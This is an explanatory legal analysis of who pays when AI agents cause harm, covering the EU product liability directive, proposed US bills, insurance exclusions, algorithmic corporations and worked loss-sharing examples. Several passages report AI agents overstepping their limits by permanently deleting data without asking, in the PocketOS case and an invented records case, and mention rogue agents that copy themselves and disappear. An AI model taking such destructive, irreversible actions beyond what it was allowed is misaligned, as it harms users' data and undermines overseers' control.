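The agent is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers its foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias treated unpredictability as a reason why nobody could fairly be responsible, whereas under the directive it is a property of the product.

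If the woman presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as tests of how the agent handles deletions. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage.
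- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

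The presumption about obvious malfunctions does not fit specification errors well, because the developer would argue that the agent freed up space as the user asked. The rule about complexity helps her more, because she does not have to explain how the model chose which files to delete. She should have a good chance of showing that a defect is likely, since most people expect software to ask before it permanently deletes photographs.

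The developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the agent. Proving that it did not know about the defect itself is not enough. This defence could help with the first case of an entirely new behaviour, but agents that delete too much are already a familiar problem. Member states may also restrict the defence.

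### Could a business that loses its data use the directive?

If the PocketOS deletion had happened in Europe under the new directive, the company could not have claimed compensation. Only natural persons may claim, and the European Parliament explains that the directive covers three types of damage: death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. PocketOS is not a natural person, and its database was professional. Its customers, the rental firms, could not have claimed for the same reasons. The people who came to collect cars were natural persons, but losing a morning is not one of the three types of damage.

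A freelance photographer is also a natural person, but she could not claim for the loss of her clients' pictures. The Commission's 2022 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* reproduces, excluded only data used "exclusively" for professional purposes. Legislators removed "exclusively" from the rule for data but kept it in the rule for property. So if an agent destroys a laptop she uses at home and at work, she can claim for the laptop, but perhaps not for a folder that mixes family and client photographs.

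The clinic could not claim for its vaccines either, because it used them only for professional purposes. A patient who fell ill after receiving a spoiled dose could claim against the agent's developer if the agent was defective. The storage company would not be liable under the directive merely for using the agent.

The Commission's AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal also from 2022, would have helped businesses because it applied to claims based on carelessness, whoever the victim was. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A European company in PocketOS's position therefore depends on its contracts and on national negligence law, without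 the proposed presumption.

### Proposals in the United States

The *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product liability bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. Its definition of "design" includes training, the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a harmful behavior would count as part of the design even if no engineer had wanted it.

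The bill is less clear about what a defect is. A claimant who alleges that the developer designed the product carelessly must prove a reasonable alternative design. A separate claim makes the developer strictly liable, despite "all possible care", for a defective condition that is unreasonably dangerous, but the bill does not define that condition. Lanphear asks what would count as a defect in software. If judges required proof of an alternative design for the strict liability claim too, it would add little to the carelessness claim. The claimant need not prove an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", but as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out, the bill does not define that term either.

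Financial injury counts as harm under the bill, which would remove one of PocketOS's obstacles. But the clause on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In 2012 the US Supreme Court read "individual" in another statute to mean a human being. On that reading, a company could suffer harm covered by the bill but have no right to sue for it, even though one section of the bill is headed "harm to business or consumer".

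Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc says developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

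The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published two model bills for US legislators in July 2026. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity when it leads to a catastrophe. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* would apply states' existing product liability rules to frontier models and direct courts to consider human control, safety protocols and testing before release when judging whether a model is defective.

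| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, or when the developer cannot answer for the harm | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, serious distress | No defect; harm solely due to a deployer's substantial modification. Care is no defence to the strict claim |
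| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Harm that agents cause to third parties | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Frontier developers only | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Neither the absence of a defect nor the model's having "acted on its own" is a defence |
| Institute's product bill | Frontier developers; distributors and deployers can share liability | Harm covered by state product liability law | No defect; unforeseeable and substantial alteration by a third party |

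The CLAIM Act best fits the clinic's $400,000 loss, since the clinic is a third party and would not have to prove carelessness. The AI LEAD Act might deny the clinic a right to sue. The catastrophe bill seems relevant only if many clinics suffer such losses, since it counts harm over any 12-month period as well as per event. If the same fault ruined as many vaccines at each of 2,500 clinics in a year, the total loss would reach $1 billion. Counting harm this way could easily matter for specification errors, because every copy of an agent shares them.

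The thresholds are still somewhat arbitrary. If a disaster killed 99 people and met none of the other criteria, their families would have to prove a defect or carelessness, but if it killed 100, no one would. Both of the institute's bills also cover only models trained with at least about 10²⁶ computing operations, so they would not cover a developer that reached the same abilities with less computation.

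All four proposals concentrate on developers, which makes more sense for errors in training than for errors in permissions. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer who gives an agent far too much access has not necessarily modified or misused it. A court would normally dismiss that deployer from the case if the developer was present and solvent. The victim could still sue the deployer for carelessness under state law, which the Act would replace only where the two conflict.

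The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to Durbin and Hawley's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws does not cover civil ones, although a developer might challenge the rule on other grounds. Lanphear thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form.

### The administration's reliance on existing law

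The Trump administration wants liability without new legislation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

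Bessent's principle is attractive, but it describes the CLAIM Act better than it describes existing law. A victim now usually has to prove carelessness or a defect. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for what a rogue agent does or how careful developers have to be. Weil doubts that existing law covers rogue agents. Stanciuc reports his warning that nobody might be liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

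Weil's warning holds when everyone took reasonable care, or when the law requires an intention that no human had. It is too pessimistic when a developer or deployer was careless, because negligence law already covers that. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security. The gap in existing law is therefore narrower than Weil suggests, but the administration has not explained how its approach would close it.

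### War torts

A similar proposal in the debate on autonomous weapons would make states liable instead of companies. Crootof distinguishes war crimes, for which a guilty person goes to prison, from what she calls war torts, for which a state pays. Under her 2016 proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, even if no one acted intentionally or recklessly. When the colonel's cyber weapon disables the hospital, the families could receive compensation without anyone having to decide what the colonel knew.

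States are sensible defendants because they choose which weapons to buy, how thoroughly to test them and where to use them. They can also pay, and a state that expects to pay has a reason to restrict a weapon that often goes wrong. The proposal does not change the law of war crimes, so a commander who meant to hit a hospital could still go to prison.

Space law provides a precedent. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

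The 2016 version still requires a violation of the law of war, which can depend on what the attackers knew and expected. A specification error victim's claim might therefore fail on the question that the proposal was meant to avoid. Crootof's 2022 article deals with this by extending war torts to lawful acts that harm civilians. That would cover many more victims and cost states far more, so states would be less likely to agree to it. Civilians would also need somewhere to bring a claim, because foreign states are generally immune from suit over what their armed forces do in war. In the satellite case, the claimant was a state, Canada.

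### Should a company pay when nobody was careless?

The argument from evidence is that developers keep their design, training and safety decisions private, so victims, in the Future of Life Institute's words, "can't prove what they can't see". The legal scholar Anat Lior counters that courts often don't need to see those decisions. If an autonomous car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. Fault is harder to infer from most specification errors, but the EU's presumptions show that legislators can make proof much easier while still requiring a defect.

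Incentives provide a better reason for strict liability. Negligence law encourages a company to take reasonable precautions, but it doesn't make the company consider whether to run the risk at all. Suppose the freezer agent saves the storage company $500 a year after the cost of the temperature lock. Even with the lock, the agent has a 0.2% chance each year of ruining $400,000 worth of vaccines, an expected loss of $800 a year. Under negligence law the clinic bears that loss, so the storage company keeps the agent and gains $500, though the two businesses together lose $300. Under strict liability the storage company would bear the loss itself and would stop using the agent. If the developer were liable instead, it could add $800 a year to the agent's price, and the storage company would still stop using it.

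Durbin and Hawley make the general point that society otherwise bears the consequences of companies' decisions. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues that strict liability would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

The clinic and the storage company, however, have a contract and could agree on a price that reflects the risk. Hugging Face had no chance to bargain with OpenAI before the attack. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for harm to strangers than for harm to customers, who can also protect themselves, such as by keeping backups.

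Senator Cynthia Lummis argues that current liability rules already hinder innovation by exposing developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, PYMNTS reports. Her RISE Act would give developers some protection from suits in such cases. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil answers that blocking state rules would leave a legal vacuum.

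The lack of settled norms of care is a reason to prefer strict liability to negligence, because a court applying strict liability doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The stronger version of the argument that strict liability deters innovation concerns benefits a developer cannot charge for. If an agent finds flaws in free software that millions of people use, the developer earns little from it, yet under strict liability would pay for every accident the agent causes. The developer might therefore abandon work that does more good than harm. A subsidy would solve this problem more directly than exempting the developer from paying its victims, but legislators would have to provide one.

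Unlimited liability creates a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Take a start-up with $20 million and a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can expect to pay only 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. Strict liability gives it little reason to spend more than that on safety. For a large developer, the worry is that one fault copied across millions of agents could bankrupt it. International nuclear conventions address both concerns by making a plant's operator liable without fault up to a fixed limit and requiring it to carry insurance or similar cover.

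Weil's solution is to increase the damages in smaller cases. Suppose a kind of disaster would cost $100 billion more than the developer could pay, and about 1,000 lesser incidents with the same cause occur for every such disaster. A court could add $100 million to the damages in each lesser incident, so that the developer faced the full expected cost before a disaster happened. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows the ratio of lesser incidents to disasters for AI. The added amounts would also be punitive damages, which US courts normally award only for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a considerable legal change.

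Strict liability also has a moral drawback. When a court finds a company careless, the public learns that the company did wrong, whereas a payment without fault can look like an ordinary business expense. Human Rights Watch objected to no-fault compensation for autonomous weapons partly for this reason. The objection is weaker if victims can choose which claim to bring, and both the AI LEAD Act and the institute's catastrophe bill keep claims for carelessness alongside strict liability. But a company that wants to keep its training records out of court may pay the strict claim quickly, and most victims would be sensible to take the money. A prosecutor, a regulator or a victim who refuses to settle would then have to establish whether anyone was at fault.

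## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and operator

A court that finds several parties liable still has to decide how much each pays. The following case and its figures are invented to show how this works.

A firm stores business records for several hundred clients. To save space, it deploys an AI agent to delete inactive accounts, and it defines "inactive" as 90 days without a log-in. An outside contractor starts and supervises the run. One client never logs in because its software collects its records automatically every night. The agent permanently deletes that client's account, and the client loses records worth $2 million.

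The developer had built a feature that asks for approval before permanent deletions, but sold the agent with the feature switched off. The deployer's technicians had set up the automatic connections. The contractor had an hour to check a list of 400 accounts, which showed the date of each account's last log-in and last data transfer. We assume that the court will compensate a client for lost data, although the law on this is unsettled.

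### Comparing the parties' fault

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Reasonable step it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose the default settings; had no part in the run | Knew from its tests that the agent applied deletion rules literally | Switching the approval feature on by default |
| Deployer | Wrote the rule, granted the power to delete and could stop the run | Its technicians knew that some clients never log in | Confirming with clients before deleting anything |
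| Contractor | Could pause the run but not change the rule | Had a list showing a data transfer the night before | Asking about accounts with recent transfers |

Superior responsibility would not apply because nobody committed a crime, but its tests still help a civil court compare the parties' fault. No formula turns that comparison into percentages. Suppose the court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 20% to the contractor. The deployer bears the largest share because it wrote the rule and employed the people who knew why the rule would fail. The contractor could have caught the mistake, but had only nine seconds for each account. Another court might reasonably move ten percentage points, or $200,000, from one party to another.

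The deployer's carelessness is the easiest to quantify. Suppose contacting every client before the run would have cost $20,000, and skipping this step left a 2% chance of a $2 million loss. The expected loss was 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000, twice the cost of the step, so the deployer was careless by Learned Hand's test.

Some clients would ignore the message, but the step is still worth its cost if it brings the chance of a loss below 1%.

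The court has to apply the test separately to each of the other two parties. The developer could change a default setting with very little effort, although its customers would then have to handle more approval requests. The contractor would have to spend time comparing two columns of dates.

### When the contractor cannot pay

The contractor owes 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, but has only $100,000. Somebody has to bear the missing $300,000.

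Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The developer pays $600,000, the deployer $1 million and the contractor the $100,000 it has, so the client recovers $1.7 million and bears the remaining $300,000.

Under joint and several liability, each party is liable to the client for the whole loss. The client could collect everything from the deployer, which would then have a right of contribution, meaning a claim against the others for what it paid beyond its share. FindLaw notes that courts usually set contribution shares either equally or by comparing fault. By fault, the division takes three steps:

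1. The contractor pays $100,000, which leaves $1.9 million.
2. The developer and the deployer divide this in the ratio of their shares, 30 to 50, or three eighths and five eighths.
3. The developer pays 3/8 × $1,900,000 = $712,500, and the deployer pays 5/8 × $1,900,000 = $1,187,500.

The client recovers the full $2 million. If the court divided contributions equally instead, the developer and the deployer would each pay $950,000.

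The developer would still owe an extra $112,500 if the missing $300,000 were divided repeatedly by the original percentages. The first division would give the contractor another $60,000 that it cannot pay, which would then be divided in the same way, and so on. The developer's extra payments would be $90,000, $18,000, $3,600 and so on, which add up to the same total. In *Gregor v. Clark*, a Minnesota appeals court approved a single reallocation between the two defendants who could pay, because repeated reallocations gave the same result.

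Joint liability is easier to defend here than several liability, at least when applied to the deployer. Neither the deployer nor the client caused the contractor's inability to pay, but the deployer had a part in choosing the contractor and the client did not. Joint liability is harsher on the developer, who had never heard of the contractor.

Several liability also weakens the incentive to take precautions. If the deployer expects to pay only half of any loss, the confirmation step saves it 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000. That is exactly what the step costs, so the deployer gains nothing by taking it, even though the step would save everyone $40,000 in total. Under joint liability, the deployer would save $23,750, which makes the step worth taking for the deployer.

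### How the answer varies by state

American states disagree so much about how to divide liability among defendants that the American Law Institute (2000), which publishes influential summaries of US law, set out alternative tracks instead of one rule. Some states use several liability, some use joint liability, and others choose between the two based on a party's percentage of fault.

The deployer's share of exactly 50% shows how arbitrary a threshold for joint liability can be. New Hampshire exempts only defendants below 50%, according to *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability*, so the client could collect the full $2 million from the deployer. In Minnesota, a defendant's fault must normally exceed 50% for joint liability to apply. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes lists exceptions for defendants who followed a common plan or committed an intentional wrong, but neither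 applies here, so the client would recover $1.7 million. If a Minnesota jury moved one percentage point of fault from the contractor to the deployer, the client would gain $300,000.

South Dakota limits joint liability differently. A party with less than half of the fault owes at most twice its own share, according to the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns against joint liability. If the deployer went bankrupt with nothing left, the developer would pay at most 60% of the loss, or $1.2 million, and the client would recover $1.3 million.

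The client may also be partly at fault, for example because it kept no backup. Suppose the court gives it 10% and reduces the other shares in proportion, to 27%, 45% and 18%. The client bears its own $200,000. The contractor now owes $360,000 but still has only $100,000, so $260,000 goes unpaid. Zavos, writing about California law, argues that all the remaining parties, including a careless claimant, should share an unpaid amount in proportion to their fault. The client would bear 10/82 of the $260,000, or about $31,700, and recover about $1.77 million. This seems right, because being the victim doesn't make the client's carelessness less blameworthy than the developer's.

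### Vicarious and strict liability

Employers are not normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. If the supervisor had been the deployer's employee, the deployer would have owed the supervisor's 20% as well as its own 50%, or $1.4 million. With the developer's $600,000, the client would recover everything even under several liability. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model bill for state legislators who want to abolish joint liability, keeps joint liability where one party is vicariously liable for another. A deployer can save $400,000 by hiring an outside supervisor, so courts have good reason to check whether the contractor was really independent.

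If all the people involved had taken reasonable care, the client would have no negligence claim. But if a court extended vicarious liability to the agent's actions, the deployer would probably owe the whole $2 million, since a careful clerk would not have deleted an account that had transferred data the night before.

Strict liability mainly affects the developer. Suppose its tests had shown no sign of the problem, so it was not careless. In a negligence case, the court would divide the loss between the deployer and the contractor in the ratio 50 to 20. Under several liability, the deployer would pay about $1,428,600 and the contractor $100,000, so the client would recover about $1.53 million. Now suppose the developer were strictly liable because an agent that permanently deletes data without asking is defective. If the court kept the original percentages, the client would recover $1.7 million.

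Under joint liability, the client recovers $2 million whether or not the developer is liable, because the deployer can pay. Holding the developer liable helps the deployer, whose bill falls from $1.9 million to $1,187,500. Strict liability for developers therefore sometimes protects another company more than it protects the victim.

A product liability claim may also change who owes the whole loss. According to the law firm White and Williams, California makes every defendant in a product's chain of distribution jointly responsible in strict liability cases, though its courts disagree on how far a statute limits this. That chain would include a company that resold the agent but not the deployer, which only used it. The deployer's liability would therefore still depend on whether it was careless.

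### How contracts move the loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's loss. If the deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer in full, the developer can recover its $712,500 from the deployer, which then bears $1.9 million ($1,187,500 + $712,500).

| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Contractor bears | Client recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,700,000 |
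| Joint and several liability | $712,500 | $1,187,500 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Joint and several liability with full indemnity | $0 | $1,900,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Several liability with an employee as supervisor | $600,000 | $1,400,000 | none | $2,000,000 |

The indemnity does not bind the client, who never signed it. The client can still collect from the developer, and if the deployer has gone bankrupt by then, it cannot reimburse the developer as promised.

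The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. In the invented case, the indemnity would give the deployer more reason to confirm deletions, since doing so would now save it up to $38,000. But the developer would expect to pay nothing, even though it could protect every customer by changing one default setting. A full indemnity therefore makes most sense for mistakes that only the deployer can prevent. It might also be fair between two large companies if the developer lowers its price in return.

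Liability caps can have a similar effect. If the client's contract limits the deployer's liability to $500,000, the client recovers only $1.2 million under several liability. A small client may have had no real chance to negotiate the cap.

Two proposals would restrict such terms. The institute's bill on catastrophic harm would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer, but a $2 million loss is far below its thresholds. The AI LEAD Act would make terms in a developer's user agreement unenforceable if they unreasonably restrict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Courts would have to decide whether an indemnity negotiated between two companies counts as such a term.

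### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance would cover the missing $300,000 if the contractor's policy applied to the loss. Until recently, ordinary business policies seldom mentioned AI, so they could cover losses it caused. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent" cover, much as they did with hacking losses two decades ago. One concern is that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims.

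In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms most US insurers use for general liability, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
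- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The deletion agent probably fits this definition because it writes the commands it runs. But the exclusions may make little difference in the invented case, since standard general liability policies already exclude most losses of electronic data.

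The deployer would have a better chance of recovering under its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in technology services. The law firm Fenwick notes that such policies could cover software errors, while cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI. A cyber insurer might refuse this claim because nobody broke in and the agent had permission to delete accounts. An errors and omissions insurer would find it harder to refuse, unless the policy contained something like the insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which rules out claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. Many policies also exclude liability that a company took on by contract, so the deployer might have to pay the $712,500 indemnity itself.

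It is still uncertain how many insurers will adopt the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most lines of insurance, but that some may charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

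A few insurers sell dedicated cover. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position, about 53% were claimed as covered, 28% were silent or unclear, and 20% were excluded. These figures come partly from marketing material and don't show what insurers would pay on an actual claim.

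AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also finds existing cover "not fit for purpose". It estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC gains if companies believe this, though the report's co-authors included people from other insurers and universities. The report also predicts disputes very like the invented one, in which a business blames the developer and the developer replies that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access.

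Dedicated insurance works best for isolated losses. If the same default setting destroyed $2 million worth of records at each of 1,000 clients, the losses would total $2 billion, and a $50 million policy would cover 2.5% of them. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers the combined losses when one underlying model fails for many insured companies at once.

### Putting agents in companies of their own

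*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

The proposal addresses how hard it is to tell which agent did what when agents copy themselves, hire others and disappear. An A-corp would have a secure digital key, and the AI in charge could give other agents tokens with narrower powers. In the invented case, one agent might have a token for listing inactive accounts and another might have a token for deleting them. After the deletion, an investigator could trace the deletion token to the A-corp and its registered human owners.

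Arbel and colleagues also want the AI systems themselves to respond to liability. Any goal an agent pursues requires resources such as money and computing power, so an A-corp that might lose these in court would have a reason to take care. This depends on agents planning well enough to weigh a future court judgment against their current task, and the deletion agent failed at the simpler step of comparing two dates.

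They favour limited liability, under which the owners normally lose no more than they have invested. They argue that owners often could not have prevented the harm, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. They add that experience might justify a stricter rule.

An A-corp may not have enough money to cover the loss. Suppose the deployer puts the deletion agent in an A-corp that holds $150,000. If no human was careless, the client recovers $150,000 of its $2 million loss. Even if the humans were careless, the A-corp could reduce what the client receives, because a court can assign a share of fault to a legal person. If the court assigned 40% to the A-corp and divided the rest as before, the developer would owe $360,000, the deployer $600,000 and the contractor $240,000. Under several liability, the client would recover $1.21 million, which is $490,000 less than without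 the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues answer that owners remain liable for their own negligence, and that courts can "pierce the veil" and reach the owners of a company that had too little capital. Liability for negligence is a good answer, and should keep the deployer liable for its 90-day rule. Veil-piercing is less dependable. In 1966 New York's highest court considered the case of a man who had allegedly divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. It held that thin capital alone was not enough to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. Without further safeguards, an A-corp would make it easier to identify the responsible people but harder to collect damages from them. Legislators could require each A-corp to carry insurance in proportion to the damage its agents could do, or set up a no-fault compensation fund, one of the approaches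 Haykel discusses.

### Common mistakes and how to spot them

One mistake is to give the machine a share of the responsibility, which shows up as people's and companies' shares that total less than 100%. Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owners. If the court gave the deletion agent 40% of the responsibility and there were no A-corp to pay that share, the client would recover only $1.06 million under several liability.

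Blaming the nearest human can cost the client even more. A likely sign of such blame is that the largest share goes to whoever had the least time or authority. If the contractor's share were 60%, the developer's 15% and the deployer's 25%, the client would recover $900,000 under several liability.

Unexplained equal shares are suspicious because they often mean the investigation stopped before anyone compared what each party knew and could do. An equal three-way split would raise the contractor's share to a third, although the contractor neither wrote the rule nor chose the default setting.

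People also confuse paying for a loss with being at fault for it. An argument about fault that cites a contract or an insurance policy, instead of something the party did, is a sign of this confusion. Under the indemnity, the deployer bears 95% of the loss but is still only 50% at fault.

Hindsight is harder to spot, but one warning sign is a precaution whose cost nobody has estimated, or one that would have prevented only this exact accident. "Ask this client before deleting its account" would have worked, but nobody knew before the run which client to ask.

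An investigator may also count one failure twice, for instance by blaming the deployer both for not confirming deletions and for not having a confirmation policy. A sign of this is that a single action would have corrected both entries. The opposite mistake is to leave somebody out. In the PocketOS case, a list of the agent's makers and users would omit Railway. A list is probably incomplete if the loss depended on a condition that nobody on it could have changed.
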